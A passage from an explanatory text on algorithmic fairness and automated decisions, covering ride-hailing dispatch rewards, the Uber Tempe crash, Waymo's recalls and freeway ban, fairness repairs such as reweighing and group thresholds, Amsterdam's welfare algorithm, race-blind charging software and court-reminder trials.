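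The training reward also penalises waits that differ from the target in either direction. If the formula is applied as written, with waits in minutes and equal weight on speed and fairness, a lone passenger in the second area produces a reward of −52.5 for a five-minute wait and −7.5 for a 15-minute one, so the algorithm would learn to make that passenger wait longer. A designer could avoid this by penalising only waits above the target, or by setting a lower β for neglected areas.

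Jiang and colleagues infer drivers' preferences from where they have worked before, and their algorithm penalizes assignments that send drivers to places they rarely visit. Some drivers avoid an area because it is far from home, others because of who lives there, but the records look the same in either case. If the system keeps learning from its own dispatches, it could also create a feedback loop, in which it sends drivers to an area less often, they appear to like the area less, and it then sends even fewer of them.

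Both projects can represent unequal service between places, the problem that remains in Cobb and colleagues' simulation after the drivers' bias is gone. Neither represents a passenger's race or sex, so neither could detect drivers treating two people on the same corner differently. HCRide's simulation also assumes that the chosen driver accepts the trip, so it leaves out the cancellations that Ge, Mejia and Parker measured.

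## Driverless taxis and the unwritten rules of the road

A driverless taxi has no driver to cancel a ride because of a passenger's name or face. But its software has to deal with other people on the road, who rely on gestures, habits and improvised arrangements. Driving was one of the tasks that Broussard doubted computers could manage. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas, so we can see how well engineering handles the social side of driving.

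### From sensors to steering

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a detailed public account of such a system in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report describes a test car that Uber ran in Arizona. The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software then classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its past movement and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. Finally, the software planned the car's route and speed to avoid any object whose predicted path crossed its own.

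A driverless taxi can fail even when its sensors work perfectly, because people on the road follow practices that nobody built into the software. Suppose the lights at a junction fail and a police officer waves cars through. If the software measures the officer's position correctly but classifies the officer as a pedestrian standing still, the car may keep waiting for a green light.

### The death in Tempe

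On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
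| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Every time the software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no history of movement.

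Fortune (2019) quoted investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report qualifies this slightly. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their movement that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the discarded tracking history probably mattered at least as much as the missing goal.

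People did walk along this stretch of road, where the strip between the carriageways had a brick pattern that looked like a path, though signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city later counted 66 people on foot there in one day, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have given the car enough room to stop. It was about 50 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. It then held off braking for another second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. Uber was choosing between two kinds of error, as a court does when it sets a threshold. It relied on the human operator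 to step in, but the software gave her no warning when that second began.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had removed the second operator from its cars, rarely checked whether the remaining one was watching the road, and switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

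Uber afterwards changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Because better predictions would not have made anyone watch the road, Uber also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### California's freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless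 cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo, which called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

Police use a traffic break when they need to clear a stretch of freeway, for instance to remove debris, and have no time to put up barriers. A patrol car turns on its emergency lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, which slows the traffic behind it and opens a gap ahead. The lanes beside the patrol car look free, but drivers are supposed to stay behind it. Even drivers who have never seen a traffic break usually work this out, because they wonder why a police car is moving so strangely and notice other drivers hanging back. If software detected only a slow vehicle changing lanes, going around it would be reasonable. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The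 Same Day*, a Waymo on Interstate 280 drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

### Repairs that did not hold

Waymo had already tried to fix how its cars handled closed lanes. American companies must file a recall for a safety defect even when the remedy is a software update and the cars stay in service. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing to the federal car-safety regulator, Waymo listed 13 entries into freeway construction zones that April and May. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between the cones in one day. Waymo halted freeway driving, updated the software to recognise construction zones better, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

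Rivers reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. That is close to the spring total over a similar number of days, but the fix may still have helped if the cars were driving more freeway miles by then. The June update also improved how the cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement would not apply to a traffic break on an open freeway.

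A fault involving school buses has a similar history. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release then changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour, and the software in some cars wrongly determined that they were in the bus's way. Waymo found the cause in October and had updated every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

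The fault persisted in some form. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo passed a bus that was picking up children in Austin, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In November the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). If so, later changes may have worked, although a car can pass a bus without being cited.

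Both faults came partly from ranking two sensible rules in the wrong order. A car should usually avoid blocking a bus and steer away from hazards on a freeway. According to Waymo's filing, its cars entered closed lanes partly because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. More examples of cones or buses may help a car recognise them, but engineers also have to decide which rule takes priority, which a human driver can often work out from the purpose of the rules.

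On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for that problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall covered closed freeway lanes. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for it and keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

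### 82% fewer injury crashes

These failures should be considered alongside a very good safety record. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than for comparable human drivers. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles on similar roads, that would mean about 194 crashes over that distance instead of 1,080.

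The human crash rate is an estimate, because people don't report every minor crash to the police and city streets differ from country roads. Waymo also made the comparison itself. But even if the true human rate were half what Waymo assumed, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. I think this is strong evidence that the cars prevent many injuries on the roads where they mostly drive.

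The average human rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful taxi driver in a modern car would be a harder standard to beat. Deaths are also too rare for a precise comparison. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over this distance.

The figure is weaker evidence about freeways, because Waymo had offered freeway rides for only about seven months by June, with interruptions. It also leaves out dangerous mistakes that hurt no one. Waymo reported no collisions in the eleven autumn closed-lane incidents, which is only weak evidence of safety. If one in ten entries into closed lanes led to a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance of seeing none in eleven. The average can therefore be low even if road workers face serious danger, and California can reasonably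 restrict freeway driving while allowing the cars on city streets.

### Why cars are easier to correct than risk scores

Waymo's engineers get much better feedback than the developers of a bail tool. People find out about serious crashes wherever they happen, almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and the car's recordings also show when it braked unnecessarily. With bail, arrests depend on where police patrol, courts dispute what should count as a failure to appear, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

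Waymo can also respond to errors faster than developers of rearrest prediction tools can. Its first school-bus update reached every affected car within eight weeks of the first known case, while a developer predicting whether someone will be rearrested within two years has to wait two years for each full set of results. Waymo can change the behaviour of its whole fleet with one update, whereas judges may each respond differently to a new risk score.

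Because the cars share software, they also share mistakes. Three entered the same closure on 5 November, and seven entered construction lanes on one day in May. Engineers learn quickly from such a cluster, but road workers are exposed to several cars making the same error before anyone can fix it. Feedback is also slower for rare practices. TNW points out that construction zones are found daily on American freeways, so Waymo had plenty of chances to learn about them. Traffic breaks are less common, and an officer can improvise a signal that no car has encountered.

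The contrast with risk scores weakens further when the outcome is not a crash. A car that waits whenever someone near the kerb might step out will rarely frighten a pedestrian, but it may hold up a bus full of people. Engineers can measure both effects, but they cannot work out the right balance from crash data, because it depends on how much delay people should accept for a little more safety or comfort. Many of these smaller harms are also recorded only if somebody complains.

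Even when everyone agrees on the goal, someone has to decide whether the cars stay on the road while engineers fix the problems. In the spring, Waymo's own safety committee suspended freeway driving, and the company resumed it about five weeks later. This time the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and Potter reports that the agency has set no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. This lets engineers find mistakes with less risk to the public, but only if the specialists keep watching the road, which Uber's operator in Tempe failed to do.

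## What technical fixes change when they are tried

Waymo's engineers can find out within weeks whether a repair has kept cars out of closed lanes. Developers trying to make a score treat two groups more equally rarely get such a clear answer, because they usually test their repair on old records. More demanding tests have now come from a Dutch welfare office, a Canadian college's student records and California's prosecutors.

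### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can change the training data, the training objective or the outputs. Changes to the data include adding records, removing variables and giving some records more weight, as in the proposed correction for patrol data.

Training normally looks for the model with the fewest errors. To change the objective, a developer adds a penalty for treating groups unequally, so that training minimises

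error rate + λ × gap between groups

Suppose one model misclassifies 20% of people, with a gap of 15 percentage points between two groups' false positive rates. Another misclassifies 22%, with a gap of 5 points. Training selects the model with the lower total of error rate plus λ times the gap. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.215 and 0.225, so it selects the more accurate model. If λ is 0.5, they are 0.275 and 0.245, so it selects the one with the smaller gap. Somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, because that cannot be determined from the data.

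Changing the outputs means adjusting a model's scores or decisions without changing the model itself. This is often the only option for an organisation that bought its model from a vendor. All three approaches keep the same target, so none of them would have made the hospital algorithm predict illness instead of cost.

### Reweighing

Reweighing is a common repair to training data. It gives each record a weight, chosen so that the label is equally common in every group once the weights are applied:

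weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. Suppose investigators flagged 30 of 50 people in group A and 10 of 50 in group B. Half the people are in A and 40% of all people are flagged, so flagged members of A would make up 20% of the records if group and label were unrelated. They actually make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67.

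| | People | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 30 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 20 |
| Group A, not flagged | 20 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, flagged | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 20 |
| Group B, not flagged | 40 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 30 |

In the weighted data, 40% of each group is flagged. During training, a mistake about a flagged member of B counts three times as much as a mistake about a flagged member of A.

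One advantage of reweighing is that the finished model doesn't need group membership as an input. But equal labels in training do not guarantee equal predictions. If people who move house often are more likely to be flagged, and more of them belong to group A, the model may still flag A more. Reweighing also assumes that the difference between the groups' labels is a mistake. If the investigators were right about all 40 people they flagged, the weights make the model underestimate the risk in A and overestimate it in B.

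### A separate threshold for each group

The best-known way to adjust outputs comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The developer starts with a finished model's scores and records of each person's group and outcome, then calculates each group's error rates at every possible threshold. The developer then chooses which error rate should be equal across groups and finds the thresholds that equalise it with the fewest other errors.

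"Equality of opportunity" means that people who merit the good outcome are equally likely to get it in every group. At a bail hearing, this would mean equal false positive rates. A stricter standard, "equalised odds", also requires equal false negative rates.

In the invented example below, the scores are calibrated in both groups.

| Predicted risk | Group A, all | Group A, not rearrested | Group B, all | Group B, not rearrested |
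|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 175 | 140 |
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 180 | 250 | 180 |

If a court jails everyone with a risk of 60% or more, it jails 40 of the 180 harmless people in group A and 10 of the 180 in group B, so the false positive rates are 22% and 6%. If it lowers the threshold for B to 40%, it jails 30 more harmless people in B, and both rates are 22%. The false negative rates then also happen to match, at 50%. Usually, setting a separate threshold for each group equalises only one of the two error rates. To equalise both, the court would have to draw lots for some people near the threshold.

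Equalising the false positive rates this way sends 50 people in B to jail at a level of risk for which people in A go home. A flag also indicates a different risk in each group, since police would rearrest 60% of those jailed in A if released, but only 47% in B. The impossibility theorem makes this conflict unavoidable here. The court could instead leave B's threshold alone and jail a random quarter of A's high-risk group. That would also equalise the false positive rates, but it would free 45 people who go on to be rearrested.

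Separate thresholds are legally difficult in the United States because they require the court to look at a defendant's race before deciding. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) states that a decision motivated by race violates the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. Reweighing may be easier to defend because it uses race only during training and then applies the same rule to everyone, but lawyers still dispute how far a predictive model may use race. Canadian human rights frameworks, by contrast, permit institutions to use demographic data to promote equity, according to *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026).

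### Amsterdam's welfare check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases.

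Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Leaving out those three did not produce equal results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's error rates, which come from journalists' tests that the city ran for them on its own data.

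| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% |

The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and for Dutch applicants in the last. The city decided to equalise the second row, the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

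That measure can hide a difference in how often the model flags honest applicants. The table's figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. If 15% of each group were wrongly flagged, the false positive rate, or the share of honest applicants who are flagged, would be 28% for the Dutch group and 37% for the non-Dutch group, because honest applicants make up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

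The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the flags with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. To correct this, the team reweighted the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals, and it did the opposite for the rest.

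This removed nearly all of the gap on the city's chosen measure. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not checked, also grew.

In spring and summer 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. It also found that the bias had changed direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city, however, reported on Openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and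 that the bias test was inconclusive.

The accounts even differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that they did, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced them, which left the city with no direct comparison. Claims that the model did better or worse than caseworkers in the pilot are therefore uncertain.

The city may be right to call the results on bias "inconclusive". If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the 1,600 applicants, and half of the applicants were women, a 22% difference would mean that about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. But if a repair is meant to prevent discrimination, there should be evidence that it has done so, and this pilot was too small to provide it.

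The training data can explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training records deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on so many suspicious cases will flag too many people unless someone raises the threshold, which Lighthouse Reports thinks would have been an easy fix. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The weights may have corrected for a pattern in old investigations that did not hold among the 2023 applicants.

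Reweighing thus met the city's measure on past applications but not reliably on live ones. The pilot affected people, because a flag could now lead to an investigation. However, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official description of the system, states that an enforcement employee first checked whether each flag was justified.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. A council representing benefit recipients had called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that better weights would not have met.

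The city stopped using Smart Check and went back to caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Stopping Smart Check avoided the risk of a new bias but did not correct the caseworkers' biases, and by mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on them.

### Six adjustments to a college's warning system

Amsterdam built its own model and could retrain it, but colleges often buy "early warning systems" from vendors that keep control of the model. These systems predict which new students will fail to finish so that advisers can contact them. McConvey and colleagues tested what a college could achieve by adjusting only the outputs. They trained a model on 168,550 records of students entering their first semester at a public college in Ontario, then treated it as if they could not open or retrain it.

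The researchers tried six adjustments on 42,138 records kept out of training. The table compares domestic and international students. Among students who did not finish, "Missed" is the share the system failed to flag.

| Adjustment | Domestic flagged | International flagged | Domestic missed | International missed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% | – |
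| GetFair | 21% | 8% | 50% | 56% | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% | 0 |
| Reject option | 29% | 8% | 38% | 58% | 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores | 24% | 9% | 44% | 55% | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | 24% | 4% | 44% | 77% | 706 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 53% | 56% | 16% | 9% | 15,485 |

GetFair moves a single threshold for everyone, so it can do little to close a gap between groups. Decoupled classifiers fit a separate correction for each group, but in this case the corrected models were almost identical to the original.

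The researchers adapted group-balanced conformal prediction to flag about half of each group by giving each its own threshold. This nearly equalised the flag rates and found far more of the students who needed help. But among students who went on to finish, it also flagged 37% of domestic students and 50% of international students. The college's advisers can handle only about 8% to 25% of students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact 100 people in the first weeks of term.

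Two methods widened the gap they were supposed to narrow. Reject option takes students whose predicted chance of success is between 40% and 60%, predicts success for those in the disadvantaged group, and predicts failure for the others. Bias mitigation looks for predictions that would change if the student belonged to a different group, and corrects them in the disadvantaged group's favour. The researchers' code treated the smallest group as disadvantaged, so both methods favoured international students, even though the model already predicted success for them more often.

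Bias mitigation took 706 international students off the list of people to contact, nearly half of the international students it had included. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests about 580 of the 706 did not finish their programmes.

McConvey and colleagues describe international students as already advantaged because the model flagged them less. That makes sense if a flag mainly brings stigma. But if it brings useful help, international students were worse served even before the correction, since the model missed 56% of those who did not finish, compared with 44% of domestic students. The correction would then have reduced their help further. The gap widened on either view, but people who disagree about the value of a flag would disagree about which way to correct it.

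The researchers also tried treating the group with fewer predictions of success as the disadvantaged one. Reject option then cut the gap in flags from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6, but it missed 50% of the struggling domestic students, up from 44%. Bias mitigation changed no predictions. Because the researchers chose the rule about group size themselves, the failure is more a warning about careless defaults than proof that every version of these methods would fail the same way.

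For gender, modification with bias scores met its target of recognising successful men and women at nearly equal rates, but it did so by predicting success for almost everybody. The share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. This is the clearest case of what McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre", in which a dashboard measure improves while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse.

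The results show almost nothing about the students whose gender the college recorded as unknown, including those with non-binary identities. The test data contained 42 of them, and only 18 had finished their programmes, so a single student shifts the group's success-recognition rate by more than five percentage points.

Some adjustments satisfied the fairness measures they targeted, but none reduced the disparities consistently. The researchers tested them only on a replica of the model, so no student's treatment changed. The college's lack of access to the model is one limit on such repairs. With more control, it could, for example, stop counting students who transfer elsewhere as failures. But access alone would not remove the conflicts between fairness measures, because those conflicts come from the groups' different completion rates.

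### Hiding race from prosecutors

California has tried to make charging decisions fairer by changing what prosecutors see. Since January 2025, they have had to make a provisional decision from a police report with names, skin colour and mentions of race removed. They then read the full file and must document any difference between their provisional and final decisions.

Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a program they developed to mask the reports. bc2 extracts the text, finds the narrative, and uses a language model to replace revealing details with neutral labels such as "Victim 1". If the model changes much else, bc2 rejects the result and tries again. Prosecutors used bc2 for at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

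The team collected police reports from across the country and checked 1,067 of them for details that bc2 had failed to remove. After masking, 3.3% of narratives still contained something the law requires prosecutors' offices to hide. The program also removes locations and a wider range of physical descriptions. With those included, it missed something in 6.7% of narratives, down from 30.0% before the team corrected the errors it found. For example, the program had sometimes overlooked abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black male. The team found and measured errors in the same reports, so 6.7% may be a little low.

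A reader may still guess someone's race from what remains. To measure this, Walia and colleagues had an AI model rate racial clues in 1,445 reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-white. They compared people within the same county, because prosecutors already know which county they work in. The results are AUC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information available | AUC |
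|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| Report without the details that the law covers | 0.702 |
| Report without the details that bc2 targets | 0.627 |
| Basic facts only, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

The model's guesses score 0.173 higher when it reads a report that complies with the law than when it has only the basic facts, and bc2's extra masking removes about 43% of that difference. The law's main omission is location, since a neighbourhood's name can reveal a lot about who lives there. These figures assume that the masking works perfectly, and an experienced prosecutor may be better or worse at guessing than the model. Still, they give California a good reason to require that locations be masked too.

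The masking largely works as designed, but that does not show that it changes how prosecutors treat people. The main published evidence on charging is a pilot that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues described in 2021. Prosecutors at a large American office conducted more than 400 masked reviews and eventually charged 57% of those cases, compared with 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of masking on charging.

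The researchers had expected little change because they found little sign of racial bias in the office's earlier decisions. In the unadjusted data, however, prosecutors charged 68% of cases with Hispanic suspects after a masked review, compared with 51% without one. After adjustment, the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers inferred ethnicity partly from surnames. But the pilot was too small to rule out a harmful effect.

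In the pilot, prosecutors changed their provisional masked decisions in 144 of 416 cases after reading the full files. New evidence could justify many of those changes, but prosecutors could also see race by then. They have to explain any change, and the procedure restrains a biased prosecutor only as much as that requirement does.

Masking might matter more elsewhere. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black people about as often as similar white people, and describes the evidence from other places as mixed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study of 36,659 people in the federal system that found initial charging decisions were the main source of the difference between Black and white defendants' sentences.

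A larger trial should give a better answer. In the trial's registered plan, *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) proposed randomly assigning about 49,000 cases at five sites to masked or ordinary review. They calculated an 81% chance of detecting an effect if masking removed nine-tenths of a 2.75-percentage-point gap, so the trial could easily miss a weaker effect. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that a randomised trial of race-blind charging had recently ended, but they gave no results.

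Cost has slowed the procedure's adoption. Poggio (2025) reports in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* that San Francisco's district attorney had not started because the office needed an estimated $1.4 million for software and staff. Offices that use the researchers' program get it free, but some say masked cases take about 20% longer. Photographs and video are also hard to mask, so prosecutors must leave them for the full review or exclude the case from masking.

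Public defenders object that race-blind charging starts too late. If police arrest more people in Black neighbourhoods for the same conduct, a prosecutor who treats every file alike will still charge more Black people. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, told Poggio that race-blind charging will not remove racism from the rest of the system. Some public defenders want prosecutors to treat race as a reason for leniency, which prosecutors cannot do if the defendant's race is hidden from them.

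### Where repairs have worked

Some widely used products have become fairer after outside tests. Walia and colleagues cite audits that found commercial face recognition made many more errors on darker-skinned women, and speech recognition made more errors on Black speakers. Later work suggests that the publicity helped push companies to improve, and commercial face-analysis systems have reportedly produced better results.

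These repairs had two advantages over Amsterdam's. First, a tester can know what a speaker said, whereas Amsterdam acknowledged that its labels depended on subjective judgement. Second, a company can make its software better at understanding Black speakers without making it worse for anyone else. Reweighing and separate thresholds often move errors from one group to another, while a more accurate model can reduce the total. The improvement in bc2 had the first advantage, because a reader can check whether a name is still in a report.

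A repair can also work when the correct answer is a matter of opinion. Racial gaps on an online work platform disappeared after it replaced star ratings with thumbs up or down. The platform had changed the question it asked customers, without reweighting old ratings or adjusting anyone's average.

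## Changing the question instead of the model

Courts can also ask what would help people attend hearings, instead of who will fail to appear, and act before anyone misses one. Changing the question can fail too, so it needs the same kind of testing as reweighted data or adjusted thresholds.

### A clearer summons

Police in New York City issue summonses for minor offences such as disorderly conduct or trespassing in a park. In 2015, about 40% of the people who had to appear in court missed their date, and the court issued warrants for their arrest. The court date was near the bottom of the summons form, below details such as height and hair colour, and the warrant was mentioned only on the back. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) describe working with the city to move the date and place to the top and print the warrant warning in bold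 on the front.

Officers switched to the new form at different times in 2016, mostly as they used up their old pads, so the researchers could compare people who received an officer's last old forms with those who received the same officer's first new ones. The two groups had similar records and offences, but about 41% of people given the new form missed court, compared with 47% of those given the old one. In a separate online test, 38% of people shown the new form picked out the right court date afterwards, compared with 19% of those shown the old one.

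The team then ran a randomised trial with 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number. Of those who received no texts, 37.9% missed court, compared with 29.9% of those who received three texts in the week before. Texts that mentioned the warrant worked better than texts that only helped people plan the journey. Only about 11% of defendants had given a number, and they were slightly more likely than the rest to attend anyway, so the effect on other defendants could be different.

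Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the form and the texts together prevented at least 30,000 warrants in three years. The new form costs no more to print than the old one, and texting everybody who gets a summons would cost about $4,500 a year. But the texts prevented only about one absence in five.

### Reminders and jail

Reducing warrants does not necessarily reduce jailing, because many people with warrants are never jailed. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) measured both outcomes in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*. They randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, some of whom faced felony charges, to receive text reminders or not. The reminders cut the share who got a warrant at their first hearing from 12.1% to 9.7%. The share whom judges jailed over a missed hearing fell from 6.2% to 4.8%.

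The texts kept one person out of jail for roughly every 70 people who were due to get them. They cost about 60 cents per defendant per case, so keeping one person out of jail costs around $43, not counting the work of building the system. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the fall in jailing runs from 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Even at 0.2 points, the cost would be about $300.

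Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also list earlier trials, including ones by Emanuel and Ho, Lowenkamp and colleagues, Owens and Sloan, and Chivers and Barnes. Some counted missed hearings and others warrants.

| Trial | People | Rate without texts | Change with texts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | 21% | −8.2 |
| Fishbane and colleagues | 23,243 | 37.9% | −8.0 |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | 13% | −2 (not significant) |
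| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | 5,709 | 12.1% | −2.5 |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | 50% | −6 (not significant) |
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 (not significant) |

The smallest trial found slightly more warrants among people who got texts, but this does not contradict the other trials. The trial was so small that, by a rough calculation, its result is compatible with anything from a rise of about seven points to a fall of more than three. Emanuel and Ho's study is a better reason for caution, because it found a large fall in missed hearings but no significant effect on jail bookings. J-PAL, a research network that summarises randomised trials, puts the fall in warrants in that study at only three points, which may partly explain why it found no significant effect on bookings. The Santa Clara trial is the only one in the table that showed a fall in jailing.

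### Help that costs more than a text

A text-message reminder doesn't provide childcare or a ride to court. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that transport or financial assistance might help people whom reminders do not. But a court could hardly afford to offer that to everyone, and choosing who gets it may require a prediction.

Suppose a lift to court costs $30 and halves a person's chance of missing the hearing. If a court gives lifts to 100 people chosen at random, 15% of whom would otherwise have missed court, it prevents seven or eight absences. If it uses a model to choose 100 people with an average risk of 40%, it prevents 20 absences for the same $3,000.

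The second figure is based on the assumption that a lift equally helps people with the same risk. Somebody who plans to leave the state may have the same 40% score as somebody with no car. The court would do better to predict who would attend if offered a lift. To do that, it would need records of similar people who did and did not get one.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a prediction system in Wisconsin schools that was meant only to help pupils. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department gave schools a risk score for each middle-school pupil. The score estimated the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time from more than 40 facts, such as test results, family income and school size.

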